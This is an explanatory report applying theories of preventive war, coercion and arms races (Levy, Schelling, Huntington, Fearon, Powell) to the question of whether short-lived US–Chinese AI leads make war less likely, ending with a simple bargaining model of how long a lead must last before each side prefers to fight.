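# Do short-lived AI leads make preventive war and coercion less likely?

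## What preventive war, coercion and a technological lead are

A preventive war is one that a state starts against a rival that is not about to attack, to stop that rival from becoming stronger later. Coercion means getting a state to act, or to stop acting, by threatening to harm it. Scholars of international relations have studied both mostly through armies, railways, arms sales and nuclear weapons. Some have recently begun studying artificial intelligence, because a large lead in it might shift the balance of power between the United States and China, and because nobody can be sure how long such a lead would last.

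That uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether an AI lead makes war more or less likely. If the lead will be gone in months, the state behind can simply wait, and the state ahead would be risking war for an advantage it is about to lose anyway. But if the lead may never disappear, the state behind has little reason to wait. Even a short lead can encourage war, since a state that knows its advantage is about to expire has a reason to use it at once. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that arms races driven by new technology seldom end in war, because each new weapon makes the last one obsolete and lets the state that is behind start again on equal terms. Whether that holds for AI depends on which state's motives one considers and on what each side expects to happen to the lead.

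### Preventive war and preemptive attack

The reasoning behind preventive war is "better now than later," as the political scientist Jack Levy puts it in *Preventive War*. A state sees a rival rising and fears that its own relative decline will bring less bargaining leverage, growing demands from the rival, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. The quarrel between the two states matters less than the shift in power. Levy applies the same logic to limited strikes. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared what Iraq could do with a bomb. Levy adds that a modest shift in power is most likely to provoke a preventive attack when it would take the rival across an important military threshold, and the nuclear threshold is his clearest case.

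A preemptive attack is an attack on a rival believed to be about to attack. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, gives the example of Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967. A government that preempts may not want a war, but it expects one within days and would rather strike first. Preventive war is started by a government that does want the war, or at least prefers it to the one it expects in a few years. Reliable early warning can therefore calm a state that fears an attack tomorrow, but it doesn't help one that fears being weak in five years.

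Levy argues that two states can have a preventive motive at the same time. Each can believe that time favors the other, either because one of them has misread the trend or because they measure power differently. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, he suggests, France may have feared the rise of Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, has held instead that only the declining state wants war early, while the rising state wants to delay it. Levy's view seems more useful for AI because AI is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Washington and Beijing could look at the same models and each conclude that it was losing ground.

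Preventive war is not a normal response to decline. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. A declining state can also look for allies, build up its arms or try to revive its economy. Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. He therefore prefers to call it a motive that contributes to war, and to treat preventive war as a strategy that states sometimes adopt. The question about AI leads is how far they strengthen or weaken that motive. Other things, such as Taiwan, would also affect any decision to fight.

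### Coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. A state using brute force takes what it wants, and its success depends only on whether it is stronger than whatever stands in the way. Coercion means making someone else hand the thing over, so the outcome depends on the victim's choice. Threats work best when the state making them never has to carry them out. Denmark suffered little damage in the Second World War by European standards, and Schelling attributed this to the Danes having submitted at the prospect of German violence.

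A coercive threat can work only if the victim understands what the other side wants and expects harm if it refuses. The victim must also believe that it will avoid the harm by complying, because if it expects the same harm either way, it has no reason to give in. Complying must also be less bad for the victim than the punishment, which limits what even a very strong state can demand.

The distinction between brute force and coercion also applies to AI. Bombing a rival's data center is brute force because it requires nothing from the owner, while threatening to bomb it unless the owner halts a training run is coercion. Both can serve the same purpose, and a government may try the threat first and then bomb, but they fail for different reasons. A strike fails if it misses or if the owner can rebuild quickly, whereas a threat fails if the owner doubts that the government will carry it out or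 that halting the run will prevent the bombing.

Schelling also pointed out that during the Cold War nobody doubted the Soviet Union could destroy Chicago, even though nobody believed it could conquer the city. One country's army can hold off another's, but its ability to hurt the other country does not directly reduce the other's ability to hurt it. So a state can be well ahead in military technology and still be open to terrible harm. An AI lead would add to a state's coercive power if it supplied new ways to hurt a rival, such as cyberattacks, and would add much more if it took away the rival's ability to hurt back.

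### Leads and windows

The leader is the state that is ahead in AI, and the laggard is the rival behind it. A transient lead is one that both sides expect to shrink as the laggard catches up. One reason to expect this is espionage, which analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think could make any AI advantage short-lived. A compounding lead grows because being ahead speeds up further progress. The mechanism that worries people most is AI doing AI research. Each better system helps its makers build the next one sooner, while the laggard, working with weaker tools, falls further behind. Researchers call the extreme form of this an "intelligence explosion," and Rendall and colleagues think the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably its early stage.

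A lead can stay the same length in time while the capability gap grows. Suppose the laggard is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If progress speeds up for both sides until capability doubles every two months, six months allows three doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of eight. The length of a lead therefore says little about the size of the capability gap unless the rate of progress is also known. Governments also act on forecasts, so the actual course of a lead doesn't settle how they behave. A laggard that wrongly expects a lead to compound has as much reason for alarm as one that expects this correctly.

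Political scientists call such periods of advantage and exposure windows. A state has a window of opportunity while it is stronger than it expects to be later, and a window of vulnerability while it expects to be exposed to a stronger rival. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his MIT lecture notes, Van Evera hypothesizes that the risk of war is greater the more the relative power of states fluctuates. With a transient AI lead, the leader's window of opportunity is also the laggard's window of vulnerability. With a compounding lead, the laggard also has a closing window of opportunity, because any chance it has of disrupting the leader's program is better this year than next.

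Arms races open windows of opportunity as one side or the other pulls ahead. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that these windows matter more when conquest is easy. In his example, a state outnumbers its rival two to one, and the ratio later reverses. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to conquer, the reversal matters little because neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to one, the state could conquer its rival before the reversal, and the rival could conquer it afterward. By the same reasoning, a given gap between American and Chinese models might be trivial or alarming, depending on how AI changes the balance between attack and defense.

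Van Evera writes in his notes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality." He quotes Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who likened preventive war to suicide from fear of death. In a 1984 article, "Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?", the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states use the windows they do have. Levy observed that Lebow's comparison of cases rested more on opportunities created by a favorable balance of power than on fear of an approaching decline. A state may be drawn to act because it is strong now or because it fears being weak later, and evidence about one motive doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

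### AGI, superintelligence and the state of the race

How much any of this matters depends on what kind of AI the leader would have. The debate often refers to two kinds, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though some definitions are stricter than others. Rendall and colleagues set the bar at the most competent humans, while *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A few writers think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as large as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice.

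Both are feared because they might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to impose its will on all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, adds to the definition that the country could keep this position indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that losing the race is much less frightening if AI confers no such advantage, and a country less afraid of losing has less reason to attack. CNAS doubts that the advantage would follow automatically. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, at a cost that compared well with other ways of getting the same result, and this might not be workable in some areas.

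The CNAS report divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A theorist of windows would worry most about the third phase, though the second may be as dangerous if the laggard sees that its rival is about to reach AGI. CNAS also warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe its arrival. In that case, neither government would know exactly when a window had opened.

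At the end of 2026, the United States is the leader and China is the laggard. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023 has come from the United States. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile."

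Both countries have nuclear weapons, which was not true in most of the cases that theories of preventive war are based on. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as training an AI model. But they do not rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state might take that risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way in the rival country.

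### Four motives

The leader and the laggard each face a choice, and the length of the lead bears on it differently in each case.

| State | What it does | What it hopes to gain | Expectation that feeds the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Strikes the laggard | It keeps its lead | The lead will soon fade |
| Leader | Threatens the laggard | It profits from its lead through concessions | The lead is useful now and may not be later |
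| Laggard | Strikes the leader's AI projects | It stops the lead from growing | The lead will compound |
| Laggard | Waits | It catches up without a war | The lead will fade |

A strike by either state would be preventive, since each would be trying to stop the other from becoming stronger later. The leader would strike because it expects its lead to fade, and the laggard because it expects the lead to last. The belief that a lead will fade therefore gives the leader a reason to act soon and the laggard a reason to wait. Whether short AI leads make war less likely depends on how strong each motive is and whether the two governments share the same forecast. If the leader expects to be caught within the year but the laggard expects never to catch up, both have a reason to strike.

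History offers examples of all four, though none fits AI closely. In 1981, Israel was the stronger state and struck to stay ahead. As an example of a threat made from strength, Schelling quotes Hitler telling the Austrian chancellor Kurt Schuschnigg that he need only give an order for Austria's border defenses to vanish overnight. Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, presumably because they expect to lose, but he names Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an important exception. His example of waiting is Britain, which appeased Germany in the mid-1930s and was at war with it by September 1939. Levy thinks the critical factor behind appeasement was the British government's expectation that Germany's gains in relative power would be temporary.

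## Huntington's case that qualitative arms races are less likely to end in war

People have long believed both that preparing for war keeps the peace and that arms races inevitably lead to war. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) asked when each belief is true and concluded that much depends on the kind of race. He argued that a quantitative race, in which each side adds more of the same weapons, is more likely to end in war than a qualitative race, in which each side replaces its weapons with new and better kinds.

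Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime buildup by two states or coalitions that have conflicting purposes or fear each other. Each side must base its level of arms on the other's. The American naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s doesn't count, because it apparently had nothing to do with any other navy. Most races involve both larger numbers and better weapons. Huntington thought every race begins as a dispute about numbers, since the two governments want different ratios of strength, and tends to become qualitative where the states are able to innovate.

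### Why a new weapon resets the race

In a quantitative race, the state with more resources and determination usually pulls ahead, and a rival that has fallen well behind will probably never catch up. Huntington compared this to a marathon of unknown length, in which the runner who is about to lose may pull out a gun. A qualitative race is more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. When a new weapon makes the old one obsolete, the leader's stock of old weapons loses much of its value and both sides have to start building again. Huntington wrote of qualitative superiority that "once achieved it is always lost." The state that is behind can hope to do better in the next round, so it has less reason to start a war. The faster new weapons arrive, the less time either side has to build up a large advantage in any of them.

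Huntington also argued that the leader can't win one round of the race and use its victory before the next begins, partly because rivals tend to innovate at almost the same time. Before the First World War, private firms developed most weapons and sold them to any government that wanted them. Governments later took over military research and kept it secret, but separate laboratories working on the same problem still tended to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. Huntington regarded the four-year American monopoly of the atomic bomb as a rare exception, because the United States had developed the bomb for an earlier war against other enemies.

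He also argued that a modern weapon takes several years to go from design to large numbers in service. Meanwhile, knowledge of it leaks, and the rival starts its own program before the first state has enough of the weapon to matter. Huntington's example was the *Merrimac*, an American Civil War ironclad warship that was supreme for a single day before it met an ironclad from the other side.

This part of the argument depends on whether the lead lasts longer than it takes to produce the weapon in quantity. With a ten-month lead, the leader has seven months to use its advantage if production takes three months, but none if production takes three years. For AI, the equivalent of production time is conversion time, the time a leader needs to turn better AI into a usable military or coercive advantage. Software is quick to copy, but armed forces may be slow to adopt it.

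Huntington's idea that each new technology gives rivals a fresh start may be harder to apply to AI. A battleship did not help its builders design the next one, so he had no reason to consider a lead that compounds. If AI systems help their developers build better ones, the leader could start each new round ahead.

His last argument was that a quantitative race takes a growing share of money and men out of civilian life. Governments stir up hostility toward the rival to justify the sacrifice, and the public may eventually prefer war to more of it. The same pressure can also lead to an agreement. In August 1901, during a long naval race with Argentina, the Chilean president told the American minister that Chile must either use its armaments or reduce them. The two countries signed a treaty the next year.

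A qualitative race mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones. Huntington pointed out that British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden battleships. Costs rise sharply only when a government keeps both the old weapons and the new. Scientists and specialized firms do most of the work, and most people can ignore the race.

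Huntington therefore thought that agreements to limit numbers made war less likely, but that agreements to limit innovation made it more likely, because they would push the two sides back into a contest of numbers. A ban on testing intercontinental missiles, for example, might lead the Americans and Soviets to build more aircraft and bases instead. He suggested that a qualitative race might be "a most desirable form of competition" between them.

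### Ironclads and Dreadnoughts

Huntington's longest example is the naval race between Britain and France from 1841 to 1865. For most of the previous century, France had kept about two-thirds as many seamen as Britain. In 1841 it suddenly raised the number almost to Britain's level. The contest over numbers subsided in 1848, but Napoleon III soon revived the race with new technology. In 1850 the French launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun steamship with a screw propeller, and the British had nothing to match it for two years. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. Britain then used its superior industry to pull ahead, and by 1861 it had 53 screw battleships afloat to France's 35.

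By then the French had moved on to ironclads. They launched their first in November 1859, 13 months before the British launched theirs. The Admiralty kept building wooden battleships through 1860, and in 1861 it asked for the largest purchase of timber in its history. That May, France had 15 ironclads built or under construction, while Britain had seven. In February 1863 each navy had four ready for action, but the French ships carried 146 guns and the British ships 116. Britain recovered its superiority by 1866, when it had 19 ironclads to France's 13, and the two navies returned to roughly their old ratio.

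A weaker state had thus drawn level with the world's leading naval power, and for a while overtaken it, without a war. This fits Huntington's theory, but it is not a demanding test, because France in 1863 had about a quarter more guns on the same number of ships, and Britain had the coal, iron and shipyards to catch up. Innovation may have saved British taxpayers money, but it did not prevent public alarm. Huntington mentions invasion panics in 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61, the last of which began in the year France launched its first ironclad.

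The British navy drew a rule from such episodes. It would never introduce a ship that made its existing fleet obsolete, but if a rival did so, it would build quickly until it restored the old ratio between the two fleets. Sir John Fisher broke this rule in 1904 by proposing the Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns. Many Germans were delighted. Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but by 1908 it had authorized only 12 Dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. One British naval expert complained that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28.

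Huntington nevertheless thought Fisher was right to build the ship first, because another navy would otherwise have done so. Several navies had been considering such a ship since 1903, and the United States authorized two similar vessels in March 1905. Germany came closest to Britain in 1911, when it had 64 percent of Britain's strength in Dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers. The race slowed after 1912, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had led the German buildup, accepted a ratio of ten German capital ships to 16 British ones.

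The Dreadnought reset the naval race, but Britain, already the leader, won again. Huntington thought this happened because the next innovation did not come soon enough. If Germany had introduced a "super-Dreadnought" in 1909, he argued, Britain would have had to start over before it could establish a clear lead. A qualitative race therefore tends toward equality only while new weapons keep arriving quickly. When they stop, it becomes a quantitative race, which the state with more shipyards wins.

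### Danger at the start of a race

Huntington identified two danger points early in an arms race. The first comes when a state begins to build up its arms and its rival has to decide how to respond. The second arises if the rival does nothing at first, then recognizes its weakness and rearms in a panic. The state that has just pulled ahead sees this as preparation for war, and may choose to fight while it still has the advantage. Huntington's main example was the late British and French response to German rearmament in the 1930s. He wrote that, in general, war becomes more likely just before superiority passes from one side to the other.

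A state that responds at once can look for allies or build more arms, which both leave a chance of peace, or it can attack. Huntington thought preventive action might be rational for a state that had no diplomatic options and doubted that it could keep up in an arms race. Tirpitz foresaw that the German navy would have to pass through a "danger zone" in which the British would probably try to destroy it, and he hoped to calm them in the meantime with friendly diplomacy. In 1807 the British had attacked neutral Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet, and a century later some people in high British circles talked of "Copenhagening" the German one. The Germans repeatedly feared such an attack, although according to Huntington the British government never seriously considered one.

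Huntington gave other examples of pressure to attack a rival before it grew stronger. German leaders considered war in 1875 as France rebuilt its army. Some people in Poland and France argued for attacking Nazi Germany in the early 1930s, and a small group of Americans wanted to act before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. None of these governments attacked. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, partly because an American naval program would have ended Japanese superiority in the western Pacific. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, after Egypt began rearming with Soviet weapons, but Huntington treated the change in the military balance as only one of Israel's reasons.

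These remarks pose a problem for his theory. Huntington wrote that with rapid innovation, arms races are "always beginning, never ending." If a qualitative race is a series of separate races, and races are most dangerous at the start, then a qualitative race should be dangerous all the time.

Huntington could reply that the danger comes from a challenge to the overall ratio of strength, and he held that the ratio each side wants stays roughly the same when the weapons change. New technology would then start a new round of competition without reopening the underlying dispute. But his account of the Dreadnought suggests otherwise. Before it, Germany had aimed for a fleet just large enough to make Britain hesitate. The new ship let Germany consider parity, so a change in technology made the weaker state more ambitious. A breakthrough in AI might also lead a weaker state to seek parity.

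### The thirteen races

Huntington listed 13 arms races between 1840 and 1958, and admitted that his choice might seem arbitrary. He did not classify all of them by type. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay, and its editor added a classification that drew on the judgment of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. The table follows that classification.

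| Race | Years | Type | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and England, naval | 1840–1866 | Includes qualitative element | Petered out |
| France and Germany, land | 1874–1894 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| England against France and Russia, naval | 1884–1904 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile, naval | 1890–1902 | Both | Agreement |
| England and Germany, naval | 1898–1912 | Both | Petered out |
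| France and Germany, land | 1911–1914 | Quantitative | First World War |
| England and United States, naval | 1916–1930 | Both | Agreement |
| Japan and United States, naval | 1916–1922 | Both | Agreement |
| France and Germany, land | 1934–1939 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany, land | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Germany and England, air | 1934–1939 | Both | Second World War |
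| United States and Japan, naval | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and United States, nuclear | From 1946 | Mainly qualitative | Still under way in 1987 |

Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the seven with a qualitative element. If the type of race made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 percent of the time. (The 9 percent comes from a one-sided Fisher exact test. This and the other comparisons drawn from the table are this report's own calculations.) Given how few cases there are, this is moderately encouraging for Huntington's argument.

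Huntington's evidence is much weaker than it first appears, because four of the five races that ended in war ended in the same one, the Second World War. Germany was a party to three of those four races, and a decision by Hitler to fight could end all three, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Without the four races of the 1930s, one of three quantitative races ended in war and none of the six others did. Chance would produce that pattern a third of the time.

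The classification is also open to dispute. The German army formed its first tank divisions in 1935, yet the editor counted both of its land races in the 1930s as purely quantitative. Moving those two races to the other group would leave two wars in four quantitative races and three in the remaining nine, which is hardly a difference with so few cases.

The evidence fits Huntington's claim about timing somewhat better. All five wars began within seven years of the start of the arms race, and none of the seven races that lasted longer ended in war. Here too, most of the evidence comes from the Second World War.

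Even a clear pattern would not establish which way causation ran. The editor of the reprint suggested that a government planning to fight soon wants as many existing weapons as it can get, while one that expects years of peace has time for research that will produce results much later. Huntington came close to agreeing when he wrote that if a state in a qualitative race stopped innovating and began to multiply its existing weapons, it would be a fairly clear sign that the state meant to go to war. Qualitative races may therefore look peaceful because states choose them when they don't expect a war.

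Larger statistical studies have had some of the same problems. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace found that war followed 23 of the 28 serious disputes that came after an arms race, but only three of the 71 that did not. In 1983 Paul Diehl found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup ended in war. Much of the disagreement came from how they counted the world wars. Wallace split them into many pairs of states and counted each pair as a case, while Diehl combined them. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison compared states that were already rivals and again found that arms races made war more likely.

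These scholars identified arms races by growth in military spending or troop numbers. Huntington held that a qualitative race does not normally increase the military budget, so the races he thought safest might not appear in their data. Their findings on whether arms races lead to war therefore can't settle whether new technology makes those races safer.

### Whether the two types can be told apart

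*The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974), a study of the Cold War, offers a more direct test and sets numerical standards for both types of race. A quantitative race required one side's arms to grow by an average of at least 5 percent a year for at least three years, and the other side to match the increase soon afterward. A qualitative race required new kinds of weapon to replace the old about every five years.

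By these standards, the United States and the Soviet Union ran an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953, and possibly a milder one from 1961 to 1968. Jennings counted six revolutionary changes in strategic nuclear weapons over 28 years, which just meets the standard for a qualitative race. Over time the competition became less about numbers and more about technology, and Americans' fear of war mostly declined after peaking in 1950 and 1951. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973.

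Jennings concluded that this gave Huntington qualified support. But the Soviet Union also had to concentrate forces on its border with China during these years, and both superpowers had become vulnerable to nuclear attack. Either could explain why they were more cautious. If nuclear weapons prevented war, they might have done so in a quantitative race too. Jennings also had no comparable polls from the Soviet Union.

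Jennings found no purely qualitative or purely quantitative race. Every breakthrough set off a race to build large numbers of the new weapon, and the Soviet Union sometimes tried to make up for poorer technology with greater numbers. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads were especially hard to classify because they made older missiles obsolete but also multiplied the number of warheads. Jennings thought this change was more qualitative than quantitative, but admitted that one could reasonably say the race in numbers continued. AI would raise the same problem wherever a better model also let a country field many more drones.

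Jennings expected a qualitative race to be less stressful for the public, but not necessarily for defense officials and scientists, who must worry constantly about a breakthrough on the other side. This weakens Huntington's argument about public opinion, at least where a small group can decide on an attack. Jennings also noted that the French thinker Raymond Aron saw the qualitative side of the competition as the main threat to coexistence between the superpowers.

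*Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) raises a more basic doubt, that arms races may precede wars without causing them. States that think they may have to fight each other arm themselves, and wars seldom break out between states that had never considered each other enemies, so some wars are bound to follow arms races. Gray also suspected that the term was mainly a metaphor, and that scholars had not yet worked out how to tell an arms race from ordinary preparation for defense. If he is right, it is premature to sort 13 arms races into types.

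Gray also described Soviet behavior that fits Huntington's picture poorly. The Soviet military worked to five-year plans and responded more to the overall level of American defense spending than to particular American weapons. It did not start afresh whenever the United States introduced something new. Gray thought the Soviet Union was almost a decade behind in missile defense, so the two countries were far from innovating simultaneously. The Soviet Union did not attack. It did not have to catch up either, because in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. Huntington had feared that agreements on new technology would make war more likely, but this one gave the Soviet Union a peaceful way out of a technological contest it was losing.

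### Whether equality brings peace

Even if Huntington was right that rapid innovation keeps rivals roughly equal, his argument also requires that equal rivals be less likely to fight. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued nearly the opposite in the same year as Huntington's essay. According to his power transition theory, a dominant state is usually too strong to challenge, and the risk of a major war is greatest when a dissatisfied rival draws level with it.

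Huntington was more cautious than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that qualitative races reduce the risk of war to the extent that equality of power does. Elsewhere in the essay he argued that peace depends on grievances as well as power, and is more likely when one state has much more power and the other has many more grievances. So equality of power is reassuring only if the two states are about equally dissatisfied. If the weaker state has many more grievances, helping it catch up could make war more likely.

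Rivals must also know that they are equal. In 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Huntington acknowledged that each side in an arms race fears a breakthrough by the other, but he dismissed the fear as having almost no basis in recent experience. Yet a baseless fear can still drive a buildup. In 1909 the British authorized four extra Dreadnoughts because they wrongly suspected Germany of building more ships than it had announced.

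Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, proposed separating dangerous races from harmless ones differently, by asking whether building up arms is the best way for a state to protect itself. If it is, arming is the right policy even though it might provoke a war. If it isn't, arming makes the state less secure and needlessly raises the risk of war. The test doesn't favor new technology over larger numbers. Fisher's Dreadnought would probably pass, since other navies were about to build similar ships. A government that rushed to develop a dangerous AI system because it had overestimated its rival would fail, however quickly the technology was changing.

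Huntington's theory also assumes that both sides are willing to wait for the next round. In a 1987 commentary on Huntington's essay, Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, imagined the Soviet Union winning a round. The West could catch up only if Soviet leaders gave it the time, and a determined leadership might prefer to press its advantage. Stone thought even people who saw no other danger in an arms race should worry about this.

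The laggard, too, may be unwilling to wait. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis argued that wars come mainly from political conflicts, and that arms control specialists had concentrated on the advantage of striking first in a crisis and paid too little attention to preventive war. He thought they should also have asked what each state expected to happen without a war. A state that is satisfied and hopeful about its future may hold back even when striking first would give it a large advantage, while one that expects its position to get much worse may attack for a small advantage.

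## How the length of a lead changes the incentive to fight

The modern theory of bargaining and war also starts from what a state expects to happen if it doesn't fight. War is expensive, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each then expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. A theory of war has to explain why the two governments can't find such a division, or can't rely on it.

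### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing explanations for why governments that weigh costs and benefits sensibly still go to war. One is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate them, so the two sides may misjudge what the other would accept. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will have reason to break it later and no court can enforce it.

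Preventive war comes from the second of these. A rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it would gladly offer concessions now and promise to behave moderately later. But the declining state knows that its rival will demand more once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He points out that if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would have had a great deal of leverage over the price of oil, though it would not have invaded the United States next.

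Fearon's longer example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid a preventive attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and Fearon thinks it wasn't worth proposing. He claims that this made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

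Both states in this scenario have accurate beliefs and agree about who is rising and how fast, so better intelligence would not help them. They could avoid war if the rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take compensating territory.

Demands that a country give up a source of strength can also create the problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. This led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. A demand that a country hand over advanced chips or close a data center would create the same problem, because complying would leave the country weaker when the next demand came.

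Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, showed that the same mechanism connects preventive wars with coups, civil wars and some disputes between political parties. In each case, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits and can't commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the stream, and the share it could lock in changes over time. The side that is weak today has to offer the strong side enough to keep it from using force. If everything available in the current period isn't enough, the weak side has to promise more later, but by then it may be strong and no longer have a reason to keep that promise.

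Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced this to a single condition. Bargaining breaks down when what one side could secure by fighting shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. The shift therefore has to be both large and rapid. Powell also argued that disputes over things that can't be divided are commitment problems. Two states that both want a holy city could avoid war by drawing lots for it, with the odds a war would have given them, but the loser wouldn't honor the draw.

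Economic growth probably doesn't shift power fast enough to meet the condition. Powell suggested this in earlier work, but admitted that plausible numbers for such simple models are very hard to find. If AI matters for this theory, the reason is that it might change the military balance in months, whereas growth takes decades.

### The laggard before the lead opens

This report's own small model illustrates how the length of a lead affects each side. It builds on Powell's condition and uses invented numbers.

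Two states share a prize worth 1 a month, indefinitely. Each values next month's prize at d times this month's, with d = 0.99, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d), or 100. In ordinary times the laggard would win a war with probability p, here 0.5. While its rival is ahead in AI, that probability falls by D, here 0.3, to 0.2. The lead lasts T months, and both states know when it will begin and end. A war is quick, and the winner keeps the prize for good. Fighting costs the leader cL and the laggard cF (F for follower). Both costs are initially set at 10, a tenth of what the whole prize is worth. The states can divide each month's prize as they like, but neither can commit itself to a future division.

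In the last month before the lead opens, the laggard can fight at even odds and expect 50 − 10 = 40. Or it can wait. The best offer it could hope for is the entire prize this month, worth 1. From next month the leader could fight with an 80 percent chance of winning, which would be worth 80 − 10 = 70, and it will accept no less than that. At most 30 remains for the laggard, or 29.7 after a month's discounting. Waiting is worth 30.7 at best, so the laggard attacks. In general, it attacks if

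d·D > (1 − d)(1 − p + cF + d·cL).

With these numbers, D has to be more than 0.206, which is close to 0.2, the share of the prize that a war would cost the two states together. As a rule of thumb, the laggard attacks if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than the joint cost of a war, as a share of the prize.

A laggard that expects the leader's advantage to last seven months has as much reason to attack as one that expects it to be permanent, provided the leader could win a war within those seven months, because the effects of defeat could outlast the lead. This is a serious problem for the view that short leads are reassuring, which assumes that a state that has fallen behind can wait until the lead ends and start again.

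How quickly the lead opens does matter. Suppose the same drop of 0.3 built up evenly over many months and the lead then became permanent. The leader could give the laggard the whole prize during the buildup, so a longer buildup would let the laggard receive more before its rival became strong. With a 15-month buildup, even this would be worth slightly less to the laggard than the 40 it could expect from an immediate war. With a buildup of 16 months or more, a bargain would be possible.

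### The leader during the lead

Now suppose the laggard has let the lead open. The leader can fight and expect 70. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize for as long as the lead lasts. Afterward the laggard will be back at even odds and will accept no less than the 40 it could then get by fighting, so the leader's future will be worth 60 at most. For a seven-month lead, the best possible peace is worth 62.7 to the leader at the start, which is less than 70. For a 60-month lead it is worth 78.1. The leader prefers war to any lasting peace if

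D > p(1 − d^T) + (1 − d)(cL + d^T·cF).

This condition does depend on T, and a shorter lead makes it easier to meet as long as the costs of war are modest. A leader that expects to stay ahead for five years can collect concessions that whole time. If its lead will last only seven months, it can't collect much, and the laggard can't make up the difference by promising concessions after the lead ends.

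The table gives the smallest D at which each state prefers to fight. D itself is 0.3 throughout.

| Cost of war to each state | Laggard, before the lead | Leader, 7 months left | Leader, 60 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.206 | 0.227 | 0.381 |
| 20 | 0.407 | 0.420 | 0.536 |

When war costs each side 10, both states would fight if the lead lasted seven months. If it lasted 60 months, the leader would no longer fight at the outset, but the laggard still would. When war costs each side 20, neither state attacks, however long the lead lasts. Moderate changes in the cost of war can therefore matter more than large changes in the length of a lead.

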